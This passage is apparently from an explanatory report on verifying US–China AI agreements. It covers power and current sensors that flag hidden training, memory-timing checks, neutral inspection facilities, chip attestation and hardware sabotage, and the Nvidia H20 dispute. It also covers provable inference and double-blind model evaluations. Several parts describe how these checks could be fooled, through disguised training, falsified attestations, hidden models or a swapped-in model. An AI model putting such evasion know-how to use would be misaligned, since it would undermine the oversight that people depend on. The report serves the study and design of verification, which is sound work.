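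The best remedy would be to make the same request produce exactly the same answer each time. This is already possible on identical chips with identical software and the same group of requests. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in April 2026. It makes each answer independent of the other requests the chip is handling, apparently with little loss of speed. The Prover would have to record its exact settings, and the checking facility would need either the same kind of chip or software that imitates it. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating a whole AI chip can cost about 10,000 times as much as using one.

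Zero-knowledge proofs, which helped with comparing warheads, could in principle replace the rerun with a mathematical proof, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a small model, so proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days.

Training a model is harder to check than using it to answer questions. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning random segments of a training run to see whether the results approximately match. They caution that a Prover might be able to produce convincing records of training that never happened, so the Verifier would need additional tests.

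### Measuring the chips from outside

Recomputation shows whether declared work was real, but undeclared work may leave nothing to recompute. Physical sensors can help detect it. Baker and colleagues propose comparing a site's power use with an estimate of what its declared work needed, and checking whether that work took suspiciously long.

A Verifier can check a site's declared work against its total power use, which reveals nothing about what customers asked or what the models contain. However, power use gives only an imprecise estimate of how much computing was done. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. Rerunning some of the declared work narrows this margin because it helps the Verifier estimate how much power that work should have used.

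More detailed measurements can do much better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a coil to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current about 200,000 times a second. A program learned the current patterns of permitted work, which consisted of idling, processing questions and generating answers, and flagged anything different. Its examples included no training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with ordinary answers, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

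The test ran a tiny model on a single chip, which was idle for most of those 8.8 hours. The chip spent less than half an hour writing answers, so the results can't rule out as many as six false alarms an hour in normal service. Even one every 8.8 hours would be too many for a large site. At that rate, 100,000 chips with a sensor each would send the Verifier more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. It would have to combine the readings in some way before sending anyone to investigate.

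An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Calculations unrelated to AI trigger the alarm almost constantly. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation.

The monitor depends on accurate recordings of permitted work, much as a template check depends on a genuine warhead. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor sounded an alarm through almost all of the chip's idle time, so a Verifier would have noticed the mistake. It would be worse if the recordings included training, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Kimpson recommends that the Verifier witness the recordings, make them on several different days, and regularly run some known training to confirm that the monitor still reacts.

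In two other studies from 2026, researchers taught programs to recognise AI training directly. According to Kimpson, the programs were right 97% and 98% of the time, but one caught as little as 43% of training that was disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson's monitor has not been tested against that kind of disguise, or against an opponent who adapts to the monitor.

Precise sensors also lose the main advantage of crude ones, which is that they reveal little. Harack and colleagues warn that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip even when its built-in protections are on. Kimpson's coil took readings 200 times as often. The Prover would probably insist that such readings go only to a sealed computer that reports nothing but alarms. It might prefer a sensor that averages over many chips, which would reveal less but could miss more.

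### Checking what is in the memory

A hidden model has to be in some chip's memory while it runs. If the Verifier could confirm that the declared data already filled most of that memory, little space would be left for anything else.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly a chip responds to set tasks. In the memory test, the chip has to hash data that should be in its own fast memory. If the data is somewhere else, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection and answers late. Other tests time the chip on calculations, either a series of steps it must do in order or large multiplications of the kind that AI models use. A chip that is busy with other work takes longer to finish them.

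These tests don't need a trusted part inside the chip or the computer around it. But Monfared and colleagues describe the results as indicators of use, not proof, and say the tests are not meant to withstand every kind of attack. Some of the tasks also use a lot of power and interfere with the chip's normal work. *A system overview* treats memory checks as an optional addition to network taps, which seems right.

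### A building that neither side controls alone

Whoever controls the site of the recomputation could steal the Prover's model or falsify the result. Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data centre", hosted by a third country or an international body. The Prover and the Verifier would both inspect the building and its machines, monitor them continuously, and share control of the doors. Nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed.

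The Prover would bring its records in encrypted form, and the hashes would prove they were genuine. The Verifier would bring its tests and would want to keep some of them secret so that the Prover could not prepare for them. Both sides would review the code before it ran and learn the result afterwards. The facility would then delete the data. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

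A neutral location matters because a host country can always seize what is on its soil. The Verifier would worry about false results and the theft of its tests if the facility were in the Prover's country, while the Prover would worry about the theft of its models if the facility were in the Verifier's. Several facilities in different countries could repeat an important check and make it harder for any one host to use its position as leverage.

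Baker and colleagues describe a different division of control, a "trusted cluster" in which the Verifier supplies and operates the computers while the Prover guards the room around them and limits what comes out. Under the working draft, no confidential data would leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. The Prover would find this easier to accept than sending its best models abroad, but the Verifier would have to protect its equipment inside a rival's territory.

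Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral facility could start immediately. They concede that its security problems have no publicly known solution, and that no civilian AI data centre is believed to be safe from a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills. The neutral facility would be an exceptionally attractive target because it would hold rival countries' most advanced models, if only briefly. It would need to handle only small samples, so it could be small and disconnected from outside networks. Scher and Thiergart still call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

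### What changes at 100,000 chips

Keeping the records would not be the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a site with 100,000 chips that answers questions at full speed all year. On the most wasteful assumptions, the Prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of text and the Verifier 200 petabytes of hashes. Disks for the text would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Larger groups of packets and ordinary compression could greatly reduce the storage needed.

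It would be much harder to ensure that data could leave only through the tapped cables. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to watch a very large building for hidden cables, radio signals and people carrying storage devices, all while the site was under constant repair. Cankaya and colleagues use a figure of one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip use, or about 48 a day at this size. Staff would keep bringing in new parts, and Harack and colleagues think that a Verifier's inspector might have to be present whenever someone works on the chips.

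Taps at the building's edge also leave most of the activity inside unrecorded. To follow a training run closely, the Verifier would want to see the data passing between individual chips. Baker and colleagues say this would require redesigning some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre, part of which manufacturers package together with the chips. Keeping the margin of error small might require a tap or sensor for every chip, which would add up to millions of devices across all the sites in an agreement. One device for each rack of servers would be far cheaper but less precise. Harack and colleagues suggest recording only what enters and leaves each group of chips that work together, though they do not know how large a group could be before too much went unrecorded.

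Another difficulty is that AI models increasingly work as agents that search the web and run programs on other computers. The checking facility can rerun a model, but it can't recreate the internet as it was on the day of the original task. Harack and colleagues say their approach is not enough by itself to verify this kind of work, because outside tools let a model bring data in and send it out.

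Baker and colleagues conclude that taps and sensors outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. They expect tolerating it to be easiest in an agreement's early years, before larger sites and better algorithms make the same share more dangerous.

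## Why would a rival trust the equipment and the people doing the checking?

A device that monitors a rival's computing usually comes from one of the rivals or an ally. Suppose a Chinese data centre had to contain a monitor that reported to the United States. Beijing would fear that an American-built monitor was also collecting secrets, and Washington would fear that a Chinese-built one was sending false reports. Buying the monitor's chips from TSMC in Taiwan wouldn't remove the suspicion, since China claims the island as its territory and the United States sells it weapons.

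The Prover can guard against spying by reading everything that leaves a monitoring device. The Verifier has no similar defence against false reports, because they can look exactly like true ones. Warhead inspectors had the same two fears about their information barriers, but a processor from 1975 was fast enough for their measurements, whereas monitoring an AI data centre takes much faster and more complicated equipment.

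### What an attestation rests on

Many chips can already produce an attestation, a signed statement about what they are running. In the factory, the maker gives each chip its own secret key and issues a certificate, signed with a master key, confirming that the chip's key is genuine. Each time the chip starts, a small protected part of it hashes the basic software before that software runs. When a Verifier wants a report, it sends a random number, which the chip signs together with the hashes so that no one can reuse an old report. The Verifier then checks the signature against the certificate, the certificate against the maker's master key, and the hashes against a list of approved software.

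Confidential computing combines attestation with barriers that keep out the machine's own operator. The owner of a model encrypts it before sending it to the machine, and releases the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation. The machine then keeps the model and its calculations in a protected area that the operator cannot read or change. This could let a Verifier run a secret test inside a Prover's data centre, or let a Prover run its model on a machine it does not control.

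The underlying features are common. The American security think tank CNAS (2024) points out that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to keep out unauthorised apps and that Google uses them to check that its data-centre chips have not been compromised. In these cases the user trusts the company that made the chip and wants protection from somebody else, such as a hacker or a cloud provider, whereas a rival state would also suspect the chipmaker.

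In a typical server with Nvidia's H100 AI chip, Nvidia certifies that chip and Intel or AMD certifies the main processor. All three companies are American. If an American data centre used attestation to prove something to China, Chinese officials would have to believe that Washington had not pressed these companies to certify a false report or alter a chip. American officials would have the same doubt about Huawei's chips in a Chinese data centre. In both cases, a valid signature would show only that somebody with the right key signed the report. Baker and colleagues add that leading AI chips such as Nvidia's lack a dedicated security module and rely on a processor that also has other functions, so there is more to examine.

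An article on Lawfare, an American national security site, argues that confidential computing is "probably enough to get us started", since AI companies and government safety institutes can already use it to produce credible findings. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative agrees for low-sensitivity computations at limited scale, but thinks that verifying extremely sensitive ones will need serious investment in data centre security. The two positions are compatible, because a company that shows a friendly government how its model behaves has much less to fear from the chip's maker than a state that exposes its best model to a rival. Independent testers have found flaws in the protections confidential computing provides, and these would matter most against an opponent with a state's resources.

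### Why inspecting the chip is not enough

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to examine chips, from the first design to the finished product, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite this result as a reason to avoid relying on any processor that both sides would have to trust. They mention three kinds of sabotage from the survey, none of which a software update can repair.

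Someone could tamper with a chip by hiding a malicious part in its design. Chip designers buy many ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, and a block might do more than its seller admits. Someone could also change the chemical impurities, called dopants, that make silicon conduct, which can alter what a circuit does without changing its visible layout. Or they could put a different piece of silicon inside the package.

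Each common check is suited to some of these and poor against others:

| Sabotage | Review of the design | Comparing a chip with its design under a microscope | Random choice of chips to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious block in the design | May find it | No help, since the chip matches the design | No help, since every chip has it |
| Altered dopants | No help | Likely to miss it with ordinary imaging | Helps only if some test can recognise the change |
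| Substituted silicon | No help | Should find it in a chip that inspectors open | Helps if only some chips are affected |

Chips also face different dangers at different stages. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of hidden malicious circuits mainly in early design and manufacturing, while attacks that deduce secrets from a chip's power use or timing are more common once the chip is in use. A chip that passed every factory inspection would therefore still need protection in the data centre.

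Ilhan and colleagues conclude that states should combine several checks and apply the strictest ones to the chips whose sabotage would do the most harm. For an AI agreement, this would favour putting the most effort into checking the relatively few processors that measure or report, and less into checking the hundreds of thousands they monitor.

### The quarrel over Nvidia's H20

China and the United States have already had a dispute of this kind, although it concerned exports rather than a safety agreement. In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters that he was planning a bill to make exported AI chips trackable and to stop them from starting up if they were not properly licensed. On 15 May eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).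 That bill covered only tracking, and chip makers would have to make their chips trackable before exporting them.

The bill's drafters seem to have expected suspicion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft did not require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. It prohibited features that would weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process, and it postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study. But the idea of chips that would not start had already been in the news.

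On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for the Chinese market. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted an explanation and supporting evidence. According to the translation in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator cited the American calls for tracking and claimed US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown. It relied on what Americans had said about the chips and did not describe any back door that Chinese engineers had found.

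Nvidia denied the charge in a statement titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a hidden control would help hackers and cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a back door that let the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence in it simply because it had a back door. Nvidia distinguished hidden controls from optional software that the customer knows about and can switch off.

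The statement could not settle the matter, because a customer has no practical way to confirm that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that within two weeks, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from buying the H20, with the strongest warnings against government and national security work. That emphasis fits a real worry about security, but the notices also helped Chinese chip makers, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing believed about the H20.

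The United States later reopened a path for Nvidia to sell a better chip, the H200, to China through licensing changes in January 2026, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). A US export official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there by 24 February (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Some Chinese users apparently still wanted them. In November a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reports that a Chinese university had obtained several H200s despite US controls. The spokesperson was not aware of the case, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

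Meanwhile, in July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding a set of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The final text of the defence bill is due this month.

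The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would not necessarily put anything new in a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal training, quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes periodic audits at the buyer's site as well as software or hardware features. The Commerce Department would choose among them and have a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

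Even the American side has not given a consistent account of what the chips can do. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March that the tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. A Chinese official who read both accounts would have little reason to rely on the industry's public statements, though being able to add tracking does not mean that Nvidia has secretly done so.

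CNAS argued in January 2024 that on-chip checks need neither secret monitoring nor back doors, because the chip's user would knowingly make claims that somebody else could check. The H20 dispute suggests that a buyer may not accept this distinction if the maker answers to a rival government. An AI agreement would at least be mutual, unlike the sale of an American chip with a location check to a Chinese company. Each state would consent to the equipment, know what it reported and receive the same kind of evidence in return.

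### Five ways to need less trust

Publishing the design of a device lets engineers from both sides look for hidden features. This works best for small devices that do a single job. Ansari compares three ways to count an AI chip's operations. The first would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would be physically exposed. The second would reuse counters that the H100 already has. This is cheap but weak, because engineers built the counters for debugging and software can access them. The third would put a "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure between the chip and the outside world. Its security functions could use a published design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, while the AI chip's own design stayed secret.

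A published design doesn't prove that the chip in the rack follows it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists several ways to address this problem, such as microscope images and a public record of each stage of manufacture. Another is to lock the design so that the chip works only after its designer adds a secret key, which the factory never sees. This protects a designer from a dishonest factory, but it doesn't help a rival who distrusts the designer. According to the paper, open hardware is also far behind the best commercial chips.

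The second remedy is for the two sides to vet the equipment together. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors review a chip's design, test it repeatedly during development and then confirm that a few finished chips match the design. They think inspectors could begin monitoring chip factories within a year. But a company like Nvidia would be reluctant to show its designs to Chinese engineers, so Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect trade secrets.

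Random selection keeps the host from choosing which equipment inspectors see. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes inspectors who name a random sample of chips by serial number, at short notice, and examine them for tampering. As with warhead equipment, the sample is useful only if inspectors can recognise an alteration.

Another approach, from Cankaya and colleagues, avoids the need for a processor that both sides trust by letting each side observe the other's equipment through glass splitters. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* explains that rivals can agree to physical inspection but probably can't agree on a chip that both trust. Each side must still be able to trust its own suppliers. That is easier for the United States and China than for a smaller country, which would have to buy its processors from one of them or an ally.

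A Verifier can also combine checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks each miss a violation 20% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. But suppose all three depend on chips from one company, and there is a 5% chance that someone has sabotaged those chips so that every check fails. The chance of missing the violation then rises to about 6%, mostly because of the shared supplier. Satellite images or staff interviews can then help more than another device that uses the same chips.

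Of these remedies, observed equipment and unrelated checks seem the most promising for the United States and China in the next few years, because they require the least trust in a shared chip. Baker and colleagues expect AI chips to be the hardest part to secure, since improving their security could mean delaying or redesigning a whole product. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip checks would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres. Ansari also argues for equipment that shows when somebody has tampered with it, a more modest goal than equipment that nobody can tamper with. An inspector who finds a broken seal can stop relying on that device even without knowing what happened.

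### Who would run the checks?

People would still have to choose the samples, accompany repair crews and decide whether a failed check was due to an equipment fault or deception. The simplest arrangement is for each state to send its own inspectors. The Joint Verification Experiment worked this way, and it spares both sides from showing secrets to an outsider. It also suits an American administration that has rejected global governance of AI. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. But nobody can settle a disagreement between the two teams, and other countries have to take their word for the result.

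Rivals could go further and set up a jointly governed secretariat, as Brazil and Argentina did in 1991 after both had run nuclear programmes outside international safeguards. Inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency makes its own checks. But neither country had nuclear weapons to protect, and relations between them were already improving. A US-Chinese secretariat would need a rule for split decisions. If both sides had to agree before it could report a violation, the accused state could block the report, but if one side's view were enough, the report would add little to an ordinary accusation. The secretariat could instead publish both teams' measurements, with each team's explanation of any differences.

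Others prefer an international body. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls a trusted verification system potentially one of the most important ways to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries could join. An international staff could act as a referee, but it would need people who understand the newest AI systems, and many of them work for the companies it would be inspecting. States also have reason to be careful about whom they admit because the United States reportedly infiltrated the inspections in Iraq.

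Harack and colleagues propose housing the equipment in a neutral country. That would protect the building more than it would protect the equipment, which would probably come from the same few companies and factories as everyone else's. The host country would still have to vet the computers and the people who maintain them.

Any of these bodies would need a counterpart in each government, and the existing agencies do not match well. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China has no clearly empowered agency to evaluate the most advanced models. American officials might therefore reach a technical understanding with one Chinese institution and find that another controls access to the data centres. The United States has an institute for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground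 for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a shift from safety towards competition that accompanied the institute's renaming in 2025.

The choice of inspectors matters less if somebody else can repeat their work. Dong argues that developers should not be the only ones with records of what their models did, and that third parties should run tests that others can replicate. If an American team and a Chinese team tested the same model separately and got the same result, each government could believe it without trusting the other's staff.

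### What a joint group of researchers proposes

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Chinese and Western AI experts, published the most direct attempt to find common ground, a paper by Shih and colleagues. They first turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

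A state could use oversight, proof and infrastructure together to check a rival's promise to test models before release. Inspectors might watch the test or question the staff who ran it, a cryptographic record might link the result to a particular model, and a monitored data centre might make an undeclared model hard to run. Oversight would mainly require trust in people, while the other two would depend more on keys, equipment and buildings. Combining them would therefore give some protection if any one failed.

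Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research and development that both would trust. Some of the methods are more developed than others, and the group expects that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing, as well as contact with public authorities and companies. The paper is evidence that researchers from rival countries can agree on a list of options, but it doesn't commit either government to any of them.

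Much of the current research takes place in the United States and Britain, a problem that joint work would also address. Ammann and Dalrymple's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (August 2025) called for an open, publicly funded research programme. The University of Oxford's new hardware laboratory planned to release its first design profile in late 2026, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*. China could study the published results, but if Chinese engineers had no part in choosing the design, Beijing might be as suspicious of the finished device as it was of the H20.

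### Would joint research give technology away?

Developing monitoring equipment together could itself help a rival. Engineers who design a monitor have to learn how a data centre connects its chips, what its traffic looks like and where its defences are weak. The finished technology would also be useful to the rival. Ammann and Dalrymple promote verification hardware partly because it would protect AI models from theft and show that nobody had sabotaged a computation. An American critic could reasonably ask why the United States should help China acquire those protections. Chinese officials could object that the project would show American intelligence how Chinese data centres work.

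Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger of working with a rival depends on the subject. They ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm, and judge verification methods and shared protocols suitable by these standards. A network tap, for example, doesn't make a model more capable, and researchers can develop one without seeing anyone's best model.

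The partners could keep the risk down by using openly available models and ordinary commercial parts, in a test facility that neither side uses for anything else. Britain and Norway did something similar when they practised inspecting a radioactive source instead of a warhead. These precautions work well for building a prototype and agreeing on how to use it.

The two governments would find it harder to establish whether a prototype of the checking equipment can withstand an attack by a state. Their intelligence agencies can judge that best, but the agencies' methods of breaking into equipment are among their most closely guarded secrets. Each government could test the prototype in private and announce only whether it accepts it. That would protect its methods, but if it rejected the prototype, the other government could not tell whether it had found a real flaw or wanted to delay the agreement.

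## How could a state prove that a safety test was run on the model actually in use?

Suppose a developer tests a model in March, retrains it in April and releases the new version in May under the old name. The published test result is genuine, but it describes a model no longer in use. To rely on the result, a rival state needs evidence of four things: that the developer ran the agreed test, that it tested a particular model, that the model got the reported score, and that the public is now using that same model.

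Even all four together would be of little use if the test was poor. Scher and Thiergart treat the quality of tests as a separate problem from identifying the model and protecting both sides' secrets. Engineers have made quick progress on those two problems in 2026, but nobody has made similar progress on tests that reliably predict how a model will behave.

### Which model is answering?

A developer can publish a hash of a tested model's weights to identify the file, but a customer receives only text. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the customer can't tell from the text whether the provider used a cheaper, compressed version of the model or cut the answer short. A company that routes requests between models might substitute a different model to save money, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

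Running a finished model is called inference, and "provable inference" means showing that a particular set of weights produced an output. The Prover first commits to the weights, for instance by publishing a fingerprint of them. It then supplies evidence that those weights produced the answer to a given question. The evidence can come from attestation by a trusted chip, recomputation of sampled answers or a cryptographic proof. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May, describes provable inference as achievable with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could use it to check whether a model is the one that outsiders tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply.

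Even a harmless repair to a model would change its hash, so it would no longer match the tested version's. An agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test. The weights also don't include the instructions, filters and other software that developers add around a model, which can greatly affect what users see. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest confirming that both the code and the weights are the same in testing and in use.

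In April 2026 Anthropic publicly committed to building a prototype by 30 September that would sign outputs so that they could be attributed to specific weights. According to *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's safety targets, it was worried about sophisticated attackers who might alter a model after training. On 19 October Anthropic reported that the prototype was running on production inference and checking that outputs came from a specific set of weights. It said it had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had already exposed one rare and harmless glitch. Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could provide the assurance it wants.

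This would show a rival government that the idea is practical inside a large AI company. The rival would have less reason to believe any particular signature, because Anthropic built the system to protect itself against intruders and can trust its own keys, whereas the rival would suspect Anthropic itself. The company's update also gives no figure for how often the check would miss a substituted model.

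### Testing a model that the tester cannot see

If the developer runs a test on its own computers, it sees the questions and may train its next model on them. If the tester runs it instead, the tester needs a copy of the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both sides. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test material in about half. Governments have another reason to keep tests secret, since a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may itself contain classified information.

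Trask and colleagues use confidential computing to keep both secrets. The developer and the tester choose a machine with a protected area, or enclave. One of them starts the machine and can switch it off, but cannot see inside the enclave. Both then check the machine's attestation against the software they agreed to use.

Next, the developer uploads its weights and the code that runs them, and the tester uploads its questions and scoring code. Nothing runs until both sides have approved all the code. The machine then puts the questions to the model, sends the results to the agreed recipients, and shuts down.

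The code can also contain trade secrets, which makes it hard to approve. Each side may black out parts of its code if the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list might allow adding and multiplying numbers but nothing that could open a network connection. The tester can then be fairly confident that the hidden code isn't sending the test questions back to the developer, even without knowing what it calculates.

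The non-profit OpenMined develops PySyft, the software that coordinates these steps. It first tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes that small trial, which used GPT-2, an old and openly available model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side risked revealing a secret.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the trial to keeping exam questions from a student. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with questions on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry body that makes AI benchmarks,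 and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. In the first test, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff judged them. Trask and colleagues report that the procedure worked but give no safety scores for the model. They put the extra computing at less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than chip speed.

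The arrangement protects the tester only if the company operating the computers and the chipmaker do not collude against it. In this trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation. AVERI could not inspect everything, because some of Google's code for running Gemini was proprietary and replacing it would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its published source code, because each build includes private signing keys.

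AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it, which seems reasonable because the company had volunteered for the test. A Chinese agency testing an American model would probably not accept it.

Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100, but *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current confidential computing is generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to clusters of many machines.

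An audit in an enclave doesn't show which model the public is using. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes adding the signed result to a public registry, so users can check whether they are talking to the audited model. A state could use such a registry for the same check if the data centres serving the public attested to the weights they were running.

Governments are interested in these methods. CAISI, the American institute for AI standards, has signed an agreement with OpenMined to study tests in which models, data or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons.

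### How much does a mathematical proof cost?

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would let a Verifier check that an answer was computed correctly without trusting the Prover's chips or seeing the model. Running a model consists of a very long list of simple calculations. The Prover encodes the list as polynomials, expressions like 3x² + 2x + 1 but far longer, so that a mistake anywhere breaks a relationship between them. The Verifier then tests whether the relationship holds at random points.

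A few points are enough because two different polynomials rarely agree. If their highest power is one million, they can have the same value at no more than a million points. Solberg's system draws its test points from about 10³⁷ possibilities, so a false polynomial has almost no chance of passing. A series of these tests reduces a claim about the whole calculation to a few claims about the committed weights, which the Verifier can check against the commitment. In a zero-knowledge version, the Prover also masks the numbers it sends so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

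These proofs are now much faster than the system that took 44 minutes per token. In November 2026 Anthropic and academic partners published FlashProve, and Solberg published a competing system called Sable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's cost relative to ordinary inference. The other figures come from Solberg:

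| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing, compared with ordinary inference | 70 to 95 times as much | 41 to 50 times as much |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | About 110 to 500 megabytes |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply |
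| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Solberg estimates that a Sable proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices for renting chips. Proving every answer would still be impractical for a large service, because it would need dozens of times its current computing power. Proving one randomly chosen answer in a thousand would add about 4% to 10% to the computing power needed, provided that the Prover had committed to all its answers beforehand.

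Neither system yet does everything a wary rival would want. FlashProve has an option that covers every token of a reply, but it applies a looser standard, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as complete. FlashProve's developers have proved the security of their protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but have only tested the programs that implement it. Sable's proofs can reveal secret weights after about 20,000 uses. A Verifier that made 3,200 checks a month, as in the earlier sampling example, would reach that number in just over six months.

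Both systems also change the model slightly, because they replace the chips' usual rounded arithmetic with exact calculations on whole numbers to get the same answer every time. On one 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg found that the exact version's first choice for the next token matched the original's 86% of the time. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Because of these differences, a safety test of the original would not strictly apply to the exact version. The AI developer would have to test the exact version and then serve that version to the public.

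The developer must also run each test question through its model before it can prove how the model answered, so it sees the questions even though a zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the tester. Keeping the questions secret still requires an enclave or a building that both sides control.

### Who checks a test that nobody else may read?

Harack and colleagues recommend that states develop the testing equipment and software in the open, perhaps with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, but keep some test questions secret. They think major states should have tests that they never reveal to one another.

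The Prover then has to let a rival put unknown questions to its best model. Harack and colleagues give the example of a Verifier that claims to be running a safety test but secretly checks whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. The answer could expose a weakness in the Prover's defences. Blocking network connections would not help, because the test result itself would contain the secret. Reporting a single overall verdict, rather than a separate pass or fail on each of 1,000 questions, would reduce the most that could leak from 1,000 bits to one.

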